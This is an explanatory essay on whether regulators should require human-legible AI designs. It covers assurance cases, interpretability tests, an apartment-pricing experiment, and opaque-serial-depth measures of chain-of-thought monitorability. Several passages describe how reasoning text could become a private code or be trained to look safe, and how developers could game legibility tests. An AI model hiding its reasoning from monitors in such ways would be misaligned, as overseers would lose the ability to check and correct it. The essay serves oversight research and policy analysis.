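# Requiring human-legible AI designs before deployment, and what the requirement costs

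## What the requirement says and the argument for it

A legibility requirement allows a developer to deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) system only if the system's structure or reasoning passes a legibility test. The test measures how well a specified reader, with specified tools and a time limit, can follow how the system reaches its outputs. Supporters want the rule for high-stakes uses such as medicine and criminal justice, where a mistake can kill someone or take away their freedom. Critics answer that the most capable systems are large neural networks that nobody can yet follow this way, so the rule would keep useful systems out of use or let developers who ignore it take over the market.

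One milder proposal, from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, is that developers of the most advanced models measure how well a monitor can read the models' written reasoning and weigh the result when deciding whether to deploy. A developer who followed this advice could still release an unreadable model after documenting the decision, which a legibility requirement would forbid.

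### Assurance cases

Engineers in several dangerous industries already have to make an assurance case, or safety case, before anyone may switch a system on. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, health care and high-rise building have since adopted it. Under the definition the paper quotes, the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

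Suppose a hospital wants software to recommend doses of a blood thinner. The main claim of its assurance case is that the software is acceptably safe for adult inpatients when a pharmacist signs off each dose. Narrower claims support this one, each addressing a hazard the engineers have found, such as an overdose in a patient with failing kidneys. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results or an analysis of the code, and an argument for why that evidence bears on the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI case for omitting the argument and linking evidence directly to a claim that the system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks. They also insist that work on the assurance case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired.

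The exercise is supposed to show that somebody understands the system. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, generalises the principle in British nuclear regulation that decision-makers should understand the relevant risks well enough to make a valid decision and accept responsibility for it. On this view, a long and consistent file still fails if nobody understands it.

Conventional software suits this treatment fairly well. Its programmers worked from a specification, the same input gives the same output, and an engineer can point to the line of code that caps the dose, whereas a neural network has no such line. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems as fundamentally different from the deterministic, specification-driven systems for which engineers devised safety cases, but still recommends an adapted form of the method for AI.

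### Inside a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them using weights, which are numbers set during training. The numbers the layers produce for a particular input are called activations. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all leading models use one version of this design, the transformer.

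Even a small transformer is too big for a person to read. The models in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) have 12 layers and 125 million weights. A person who looked at one weight a second would need about four years to see them all. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats this as opacity in practice and distinguishes it from opacity in principle, where no human, whether developer or user, can understand the system at all. The paper holds that virtually every system that learns from large data sets is opaque in both ways.

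More time would not solve the problem, because a single number seldom has a meaning of its own. A network can represent more features than it has neurons (the individual units in a layer) by spreading each feature over many of them. One neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated concepts, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. For regulatory purposes, a system is opaque if no human can follow its internal computation in terms that predict its behaviour.

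Researchers can try to explain such a model's outputs after training by using a separate method, such as altering parts of the input and recording how the answer changes. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fidelity gap" in many of these methods, meaning that the explanation approximates the model and can differ from what the model computed. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which the developer constrains during training so that its own workings serve as the explanation.

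Language models also produce something that looks like an explanation. After a model has learned to predict a large body of text, developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards good attempts, and the weights change to make similar attempts more likely. Many recent models learn in this way to write a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps written out before an answer or action. Korbak and colleagues note that developers do not usually grade these steps directly. Training therefore changes the steps mainly according to whether they help or hinder the model in reaching a rewarded answer. The model still uses the text in its computation. Information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones and can return to the first layer only through a token the model has written, so on a hard enough problem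 the model has to do some of its working in the text.

### Structure, reasoning and output

A rule could demand legibility of three different things, and the dosing software shows how far apart they are. The hospital might buy a model with a legible structure, such as a sum of separate curves:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here f₀ is a starting dose, and each later term depends on one fact about the patient. With invented numbers, the model might start at 5 mg, subtract 1 mg for age and 1.5 mg for weak kidneys, and recommend 2.5 mg. A pharmacist can inspect the kidney curve by itself. If it rises where it should fall, she has found an error that would affect every patient with weak kidneys, before the hospital treats any of them.

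A language model could read the same patient's notes and write that it recommends 2.5 mg, half the usual 5 mg, because the kidneys work poorly and no other drug interferes. The pharmacist can follow this reasoning for that patient, but she cannot deduce from it what the model will recommend for the next one. The reasoning also may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match the computation that produced the dose.

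Or the rule might apply only to the output. The software could then arrive at 2.5 mg by any method, as long as it gave a justification that she could check against a published dosing table. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use "legibility" in this narrow sense in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They distinguish it from explainability, which concerns how the model reasoned, and say that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings.

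The distinction affects which errors people can catch, and when. Suppose the software has picked up that most kidney patients are on one ward, and lowers the dose for everyone there. Nearly all its doses pass inspection until the hospital moves its kidney patients to another ward, when the doses go wrong. Someone reading the structure would have seen a term for the ward, and someone reading the reasoning might have noticed it if the model had written it down. A pharmacist checking outputs could catch the bad doses only one at a time, after the move, and only because there is a table to check them against. Many high-stakes decisions have no such table. A legibility requirement as defined above covers structure or reasoning, so a checkable output alone would not satisfy it.

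### The argument and its weak points

The case for the requirement has four premises.

1. To approve a system for high-stakes use, a regulator needs grounds for predicting its behaviour in conditions that nobody has tested.
2. Testing an opaque system cannot supply those grounds.
3. A legible design can supply them.
4. The cost of legibility is bearable, and a regulator can enforce the rule.

The conclusion is that regulators should approve only legible designs for such uses.

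Hardly anyone denies that approval looks forward, since next year's patients are not the ones in the test set. What critics deny is that the grounds must include knowing how the thing works. Regulators license medicines chiefly on the results of clinical trials, and for well over a century doctors gave general anaesthetics without an agreed account of their mechanism. Critics often cite aviation too, where manufacturers test how parts withstand bird strikes. That comparison is weaker. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that the bird-strike test is one step among many. (Careful development is not the same as a legible mechanism, so aviation does not clearly favour the supporters either.)

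Medicine is the harder case for supporters of the requirement. Their best reply is that a trial tests a drug on the kind of people who will take it, at the dose doctors will prescribe, whereas a general-purpose model meets new tasks and people trying to make it fail. This seems right about general-purpose models, but it is much less convincing for software that does one narrow job in a stable setting.

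Premise 1 therefore holds if the grounds may be statistical, but the argument then depends on how much test results can show. If a system passes n independent tests, drawn from the conditions of actual use, without a failure, then with 95 per cent confidence its failure rate is below about 3/n. Three thousand faultless recommendations would support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand, which is good enough for some uses. For the rarest and worst failures, this kind of testing is impractical. Aviation authorities, for example, want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

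The bound also assumes that test conditions resemble those in which the system will be used, which is risky to assume for neural networks. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) points out that small changes in a network's input may produce chaotic changes in its output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee its behaviour. Premise 2 therefore holds for rare catastrophes and for shifting conditions, but it is false as a general statement about opaque systems. A supporter of the requirement has to specify which failures the rule is meant to address.

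The illusion of explanatory depth is a problem for premise 3: people believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield warns that reviewers may mistake familiarity or fluent text for understanding. A design can also look readable without being informative. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* reports that too much pressure towards clear-cut units produced units that were perfectly crisp but completely uninformative, until a change to the training objective fixed them. These problems don't refute the premise, but they mean that legibility gives grounds for prediction only if someone checks that readers can in fact predict. Readers also don't need to see every detail. Bloomfield, following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, argues that useful understanding leaves things out and that a fully detailed account may obscure what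 matters.

The argument has another logical gap. Even if a legible design does supply the grounds, something else might supply them too. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose guarding the opaque component by surrounding it with simpler, conventionally engineered ones. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they urge engineers to concentrate on the "safe use of AI" rather than on "safe AI". In the hospital, a guard could be a few lines of ordinary code that reject any dose above the maximum for the patient's kidney function. Where such a guard catches the dangerous outputs, most of the reason for the requirement disappears. However, this guard would not catch a dose that is within the limits but wrong for the patient.

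### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy, computing power or time that a developer gives up to make a system legible, compared with the best opaque alternative. The idea comes from the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making an AI system behave as intended. In his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the researcher Jan Leike divides this burden into lost performance, development effort and delay. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly distinguishes between performance, cost and date.

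The loss from requiring legibility is easiest to measure in accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues trained one model purely to get grade-school mathematics problems right, and another to get them right in a form that a smaller model could check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports their accuracies as 80 and 60 per cent respectively, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points. That figure measures the effect of making a model's output checkable, so it is poor evidence of what would be lost by making its structure legible.

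A developer can sometimes buy lost accuracy back with computing power. If a legible model must produce two answers and keep the better one to match an opaque rival's single answer, it uses twice the computing power, and the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four attempts, but only on one task in ten, average use rises from 1 run per task to 1.3, a tax of 30 per cent. (Leike's essay has 40 per cent for this case, because it counts all four attempts and not the three extra ones.)

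The last form the tax can take is a delay in reaching the market. Leike reports that the alignment training of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, took about nine months, and that by the time he wrote, his team could do it in three by reusing code and data. If making a product legible took as long, and an opaque rival went on sale without that step, the tax would be a delay of nine months at first and three later on.

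A tax can also be negative. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model with OpenAI's alignment training to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 without it. That training aimed at helpfulness, not legibility, but the result is a reason to measure whether legibility reduces performance before assuming that it does. Gao and colleagues describe a severe trade-off between transparency and power in older interpretable models and say that recent designs remain competitive, although every design principle in their survey still has a drawback.

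The objection to premise 4 concerns market competition. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike judges that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to a competitor, unless somebody enforces a common standard on all of them. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable in work that faces no competitor, such as using AI for safety research. The two halves of premise 4 therefore depend on each other. A sizeable tax is bearable in a competitive market only if the rule binds every seller, which requires inspectors to have a test that developers cannot game.

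Such a test is hard to design for written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues fear that even showing the chain of thought to users would put developers under pressure to train it to look safe, and that this training could make it useless for monitoring. A regulator who graded the same text would create the same pressure, because the developer's licence would depend on the grade.

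## Definitions of legibility that a regulator could test

A regulator can enforce a legibility requirement only if different inspectors would usually reach the same verdict on the same system. Some tests that researchers have proposed measure what people can do with a model in front of them. In others, which need no human subjects, an engineer calculates how much computation a design can do between one piece of readable text and the next.

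### Simulation, parts and learning algorithms

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton objected that researchers were calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three ways people might understand how a model works.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters (such as its weights) and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as the kidney curve does in the hospital's dosing model. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, will settle on a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

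A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. A linear model with ten thousand inputs is too long to work through by hand, and one whose inputs are elaborate formulas devised by engineers has parts that a doctor can't interpret. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can also grow too large to follow. Lipton argues that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A regulator therefore can't just publish a list of approved model types. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's three notions, caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

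Algorithmic transparency is the least useful of the three for approving a system. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) counts a method that finds the most similar past case and copies its answer as transparent, since anyone can understand that procedure. If the hospital ran this method over ten million old records, the pharmacist would know exactly how it worked but could not predict the next dose it would recommend.

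The argument for the requirement depends on having grounds to predict behaviour, and simulation comes closer to providing them. But the word "reasonable" is too vague to test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no set protocol for measuring simulatability. Its survey used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while an earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's actual output. A regulator would have to specify the details. It might give a pharmacist the dosing model, a calculator and 20 patients, allow two minutes for each, and require her answer to be within 0.5 mg of the model's dose for at least 18 of them.

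### Evaluation with and without people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts such tests by how closely they resemble the model's actual use. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real job. For example, pharmacists would check doses with and without seeing the model's workings, and researchers would count the errors they caught. The paper suggests comparing the result with how much an explanation written by another person helps.

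Human-grounded evaluation replaces the real task with a simpler one that lay people can do. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output. These tests are cheaper, and researchers can recruit far more people for them.

Functionally grounded evaluation scores a model on a measurable stand-in for legibility, such as the number of levels in a decision tree, without testing people. This will appeal to regulators because the measurement is inexpensive and every inspector gets the same number. But Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it appropriate mainly after experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks what readers can do. Without such experiments, a five-level limit on trees would rest on an impression that readers can manage five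 levels.

They also expect the right standard to vary with the reader's expertise and the time available. A nurse at a bedside may have seconds, while an investigator looking for discrimination may have days. A single national threshold for legibility would suit neither.

### An experiment with apartment prices

Experiments have also tested whether people who can simulate a model catch its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total and hypotheses registered in advance.

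In the first, 1,250 people in the United States estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. They were split into five groups of about 250. One group worked unaided, and the other four had help from a linear model. The model used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight facts on the screen, and the screen either showed or hid the model's weights. The researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions matched on nearly every apartment, so differences among those four groups came from how the model was presented.

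Participants practised on ten apartments and then faced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were included to test whether participants would follow the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and an invented one with three.

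People who saw the weights of the two-factor model were the best at guessing its predictions, so the two-factor model with visible weights was the most legible version by the standard of simulation. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-factor model with hidden weights. They would have done better to follow it, since its estimates were more accurate than theirs. On the three-bathroom apartment, where the model's price was far too high, people who could see the weights corrected it less than people who could not (p = 0.003). On the two-bathroom apartment, the size of the correction did not differ significantly between the groups.

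In an unplanned analysis, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions, behind even those who saw no weights. A linear model with eight inputs is among the simplest in machine learning, and many lists of interpretable models would include it without further testing.

A repeat of the experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave much the same results. In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd floor plans. They tested this on another 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was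 no significant difference when there was one.

The participants were lay people using one kind of model on one kind of problem, so pharmacists checking doses might behave differently. But the experiments are good evidence that a regulator can't assume people will catch a model's errors just because they can predict its output. If legibility is meant to let users overrule the model, the regulator has to test whether they overrule it when it is wrong.

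Supporters of the requirement can point to how the trap apartments were found. The researchers read the weights, saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and say that a hidden model would have been harder to debug. Like an inspector reviewing a model before approval, they had time and were looking for faults. The experiments compared shoppers, not inspectors, with and without access to the weights, though a comparison of inspectors would bear more directly on a legibility requirement.

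### Opaque serial depth

No pharmacist could simulate a large language model under any time limit, so a regulator might instead ask how much reasoning the design allows the model to do without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that information in a transformer can return from the last layer to the first only through a written token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this observation to quantify how much unwritten reasoning a design allows.

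Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a system can run without passing through a step that humans can read. To measure it, three researchers at Google DeepMind treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, or gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. A thousand gates in a row add a thousand steps to the depth, but a thousand working side by side add only one, so the measure captures step-by-step reasoning regardless of how much work happens in parallel.

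Many different circuits can compute the same function f, so the formal definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C ( max over paths P in C ( length of P ) )

The definition limits the circuit's size to a polynomial in the number of weights. Without this limit, a table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit, even though it would be physically impossible to build. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

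Before the calculation starts, someone has to mark certain points in the circuit, called nodes, as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens.

1. Start at an interpretable node and trace backwards through the operations that feed it.
2. Charge one step for an operation on one or two numbers. For adding up n numbers, charge log₂ n, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on.
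3. At each operation, add its charge to the largest total among the operations that feed it.
4. Stop tracing along a path when it reaches another interpretable node.
5. Do the same from every interpretable node and report the largest total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through the example of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

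- First hidden layer: one step to multiply the input by a weight and one for the function, which makes 2.
- Second hidden layer: one step to multiply, two to add four numbers and one for the function, which makes 4.
- Output: one step to multiply and two to add four numbers, which makes 3.

The depth is 9 if only the input and the output count as interpretable. If an inspector decided that she could also read the first hidden layer, the longest unread stretch would run from that layer to the output, and the depth would fall to 7. If she decided that she could read both hidden layers, it would fall to 4. A developer could therefore lower the score without changing the network, by persuading the inspector that more layers are readable.

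For Gemma 3, a family of Google language models with published weights, the bounds on depth calculated by hand are 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion weights, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times the weights of the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's bound.

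Design changes can matter far more. Some experimental models use latent reasoning, which feeds the final activations straight back into the first layer without writing a token. Each such step adds another full pass through the network, so a model like the smallest Gemma 3 would have a depth of about 4.5 million if it took a thousand of them. If a model could also store activations in a lasting memory and build on them later, its architecture alone would not limit its depth.

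A depth of 4,490 supports only the claim that the model must put long chains of reasoning into its text, where somebody has a chance of reading them. The model is still not legible, because its computation between two tokens is as unreadable as before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable node is only a snapshot of the computation and falls far short of explaining the algorithm.

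One proposal gives two ways to decide whether a node is interpretable. An inspector can test whether readers, usually other language models, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, which is what monitorability scores measure. Or the inspector can look at how the developer trained the node. If a model learned to write text by imitating people, the text should mean roughly what people would mean by it, unless later training has changed its meaning.

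### Nodes rooted in natural language

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns the idea of checking a node's training into a rule. It counts a node as readable only if it is "natural-language-rooted". The model must have learned in its initial training to produce human-understandable material at that node, which can include code or images as well as prose. Since then, the developer must not have added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or raw activations, or altered the model so that it treats its tokens as an encoding of some other kind of data.

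The rule also forbids developers from sending the training signal backwards through the node. In ordinary training, the step that picks a token blocks this signal, so training cannot directly adjust the token to suit later layers. If the signal got through, it could reshape the node's contents into whatever was most useful to the next stage of the network, with no pressure to keep a human meaning. Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions already imply this one, but they state it separately because breaking it is the most likely way for a node to become unreadable.

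One loophole shows why the Redwood rule needs such detailed conditions. Suppose a developer has a model that reasons in activations, and adds one component that translates the activations into a block of English and another that translates the English back. Every step now nominally passes through text. But if the translation loses almost nothing, the English is just another encoding of the activations, and its apparent meaning may have nothing to do with the reasoning. These text nodes fail the rule because training has made the words carry opaque data.

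A system's NLS depth is the length of the longest path between its natural-language-rooted nodes. An inspector can work it out before training begins, from the architecture, the training plan and the intended use. This helps a regulator, because a developer who has already spent a fortune on training will fight much harder for approval than one who has only a plan.

The drawback is that the rule ignores whether the text turns out to be readable. If ordinary reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, its nodes still count as readable and its NLS depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues intend this. Nobody can tell before training whether the text will stay clear, so a rule that depended on clarity would lose its main advantage. Like Korbak and colleagues, they also fear that developers would train the text to look good, and they suspect that garbled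 text will be easier to repair in a model of low depth. These are reasonable grounds for the definition, but a model could pass the test without writing one intelligible sentence, so somebody would still have to read the text after training.

Redwood is more specific than Google DeepMind about what counts as readable, and it counts steps more leniently because it allows a single gate to perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers. Under its rules, the smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of at most 1,954. That total comes from 22 layers that use only a short stretch of the preceding text, at 73 steps each, 4 layers that use all of it, at 79 steps each, and 32 steps to produce the token. Google DeepMind's hand calculation for the same model gives 4,490, and its automatic calculator, which takes seconds rather than the hours a hand calculation can take, gives 5,728. A legal limit on depth would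 be meaningless unless it specified the counting method. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both figures calculated the same way.

Sheffield and colleagues find no openly available chain-of-thought model with an NLS depth above 17,000. A limit below that could exclude models for the wrong reason. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 12,200 steps of the depth come from a routine that repeatedly rescales sets of just 16 numbers and uses nothing learned in training. The researchers call the model's high score a flaw in their definition and would exempt the routine. A regulator could do the same, but each exemption brings back the case-by-case judgement that a numerical limit was meant to avoid.

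A loose limit, by contrast, could allow models that are hard to monitor. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, whom Sheffield and colleagues cite, the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A cap at twice GPT-4's depth would therefore have allowed Astra, even though its chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of OpenAI's earlier models. The cause of this decline is unclear, though greater depth may well have contributed.

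### DiffusionGemma, a hard case

DiffusionGemma, a 2026 Google DeepMind model, generates text in blocks of 256 tokens rather than one token at a time. It fills a block with random tokens, then revises the whole block up to 48 times, until the text settles. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens, which people can read, and a list of numbers for each position, which people can't read directly. Each list blends the tokens that the model currently rates as likely for that position.

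Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its opaque serial depth both ways. If the lists are opaque, all 48 revisions form one unread chain, with a depth of up to 608,016. That is 28.6 times the figure for the Gemma 4 model from which Google DeepMind adapted it. If the lists are readable, the chain breaks after every revision and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger number is a worst case.)

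To find out which answer was right, the researchers removed most of the information from the lists, keeping only tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 3 per cent and flattening everything else. The modified model scored as well as the original on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The researchers also examined the surviving tokens on 800 prompts from real users. Even in the earliest revisions, over 85 per cent of these tokens either matched the final token at or near the same position or had a similar meaning. Most of what passes between revisions therefore seems to be a rough draft of the answer.

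A draft can contain reasoning that the final text omits. In one trial the researchers asked for a sequence of numbers, each calculated from earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". Someone reading only the final text would miss a step that the later numbers depended on. Engels and colleagues therefore distinguish between understanding snapshots of a computation and understanding the process that connects them. They call understanding the process algorithmic transparency, and they think it is harder to achieve in DiffusionGemma than in an ordinary language model. Lipton uses the same phrase for the training procedure.

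Sheffield and colleagues place DiffusionGemma among the designs with high depth because its lists of numbers initially had no clear human meaning. They welcome the attempt to decode the lists but expect such methods to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues concede that their argument is not conclusive and that different training might have produced a far more opaque model.

The evidence that this model's lists are mostly readable seems good, but it came from experiments on the finished model, so it can't help a regulator who wants to decide before training. A workable compromise would be to presume that such designs are opaque and let the developer rebut the presumption by selling only the restricted version. Since that version did as well on the tests, the loss of accuracy from requiring legibility would be close to zero. The restricted version would probably still fail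 the Redwood rule, which excludes blends of tokens even when each token is an ordinary word.

### The tests compared

The thresholds in this table are illustrations, apart from the suggestion to compare depth with that of a public model.

| Test | Reader | Usable before training? | How a developer could game it | Possible threshold | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A named professional with a time limit | No | Supply easy cases | 18 of 20 outputs within a set margin | Whether the reader notices that the model is wrong |
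| Meaning of parts | An inspector who knows the subject | Partly, by fixing the model's form | Give complicated inputs familiar names | A confirmed meaning for every input and term | How the parts combine, and the size of the whole |
| Understanding of the training procedure | A mathematician | Yes | Feed unreadable inputs to a well-understood procedure | Proof that training reaches one solution | What the trained model will do in a given case |
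| Trial on the real task | The people who will use the system | No | Recruit unusually good users or plant obvious errors | More errors caught than without the explanation | Kinds of error that the trial did not include |
| Limit on size | None | Yes | Pack several conditions into one question | Five levels in a tree | Whether anyone understands the result |
| Opaque serial depth, as in Brown-Cohen and colleagues | None for the count; an inspector to judge which nodes are readable | Yes, unless she needs to test the text | Claim that doubtful nodes are readable | A multiple of a public model's depth | Reasoning within the permitted depth, and dishonest text |
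| NLS depth, as in Sheffield and colleagues | An inspector of designs and training plans | Yes | Let ordinary training turn the text into a private code | A multiple of a public model's depth | Text that has become garbled |

These tests often disagree, even on very simple models. Suppose a decision tree has about a million branches, each ending in a recommended dose. If the tree is balanced, each patient's path has only 20 questions, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A pharmacist can follow that path in a couple of minutes and understand every question on it, but reading the whole tree at one question a second would take her 12 days nonstop. Lipton accounts for this difference by suggesting that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single output. A limit on size would exclude the tree, but a limit on depth would easily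 allow it, because a circuit could check every question at once, combine the 20 answers along each path, and add up the results in 27 steps.

Whether this tree is legible also depends on which tools the rule allows. A short program could search all million branches for doses above the legal maximum and print the path to each one. An inspector allowed to use it could check the doses for every possible patient instead of only a sample.

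The network with a depth of 9 gives nearly the reverse result. It has 24 weights, so a person with a calculator could work out its output in a few minutes, but its eight hidden neurons may not mean anything and nobody can guarantee what its training will produce. An inspector who insisted on meaningful parts would reject it. That would be a mistake, because the network has one input and one output, so she could plot all its behaviour as a line on graph paper.

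A readable model can also pass nearly every test and still mislead. Lipton mentions that flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether a model also accounts for factors such as old age. Suppose vaccination halves the risk in every age group, from 20 to 10 per cent among the old and from 2 to 1 per cent among the young, and that 900 of 1,000 old people and 100 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated. Then 9.1 per cent of the vaccinated catch flu, compared with 3.8 per cent of the unvaccinated. A model whose only input is vaccination status will correctly predict that vaccinated people are more likely to catch flu.

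Anyone can simulate this model. Its one input has an obvious meaning, its training procedure has a single solution, and its depth is trivial. A reader can predict its output perfectly and still wrongly conclude that the hospital should stop vaccinating. To catch that mistake, the regulator would have to run a trial in which doctors use the model to decide whom to vaccinate, then count how many patients get flu.

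## Interpretable models for credit, medicine and justice

Banks, hospitals and courts keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age or number of missed payments. The case for requiring legibility is strongest for predictions from such tables, because a readable model is often as accurate as an opaque one, or nearly so. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

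### Rudin's argument

Her argument has four premises.

1. Post-hoc explanations of opaque models are unreliable.
2. Opaque models also lead their users into mistakes that a readable model would prevent.
3. Where data have meaningful columns, an interpretable model is usually about as accurate as an opaque one.
4. In high-stakes decisions, the extra work of building an interpretable model is worth its cost.

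The argument for Premise 1 is that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model. Any explanation that people use alongside the model must therefore differ from it in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly and still give the wrong reasons for them. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica imitated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an imitation can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS may have calculated without it. This is a good objection to explanations that imitate a model, but it does not apply to narrower claims, such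 as a proof that a higher income never worsens an applicant's credit score. An engineer might prove that about an opaque model without imitating the rest of its behaviour.

For premise 2, Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but they can't tell how far to adjust a score whose workings are secret, and some may not know that they need to. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ of the forms, or 73 per cent, will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent for a model with three inputs. (This is really an argument for short models, since an opaque model could also have three inputs.)

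Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This is milder than a legibility requirement, because developers could still sell an opaque system that outperformed the interpretable ones. As a weaker alternative, she suggests requiring developers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She warns that the ban, if applied too broadly, could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would help people.

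### Points, rules and curves

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. Criminologists have built such systems by hand since at least 1928, and doctors have developed hundreds. Rudin gives an example that a program called RiskSLIM derived from data, which predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years:

- two or more prior arrests: 1 point
- a longer record of prior arrests: 1 further point
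- a prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance: 1 point
- aged 18 to 24 at release: 1 point
- aged 40 or over at release: −1 point

The total score, s, converts into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s))

A score of 1 means a 50 per cent risk of arrest, and each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A man released at 22 with two prior arrests, one of them for breaking a local ordinance, gets a point for having two arrests, a point for the ordinance and a point for his age. His score of 3 means a risk of 88.1 per cent. If he were released at 30 with the same record, he would score 2 and his risk would be 73.1 per cent.

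Suppose the judge learns that the ordinance arrest was a case of mistaken identity. The 22-year-old then has only one prior arrest and loses two points, and the judge can work out on paper that his risk falls to 50 per cent.

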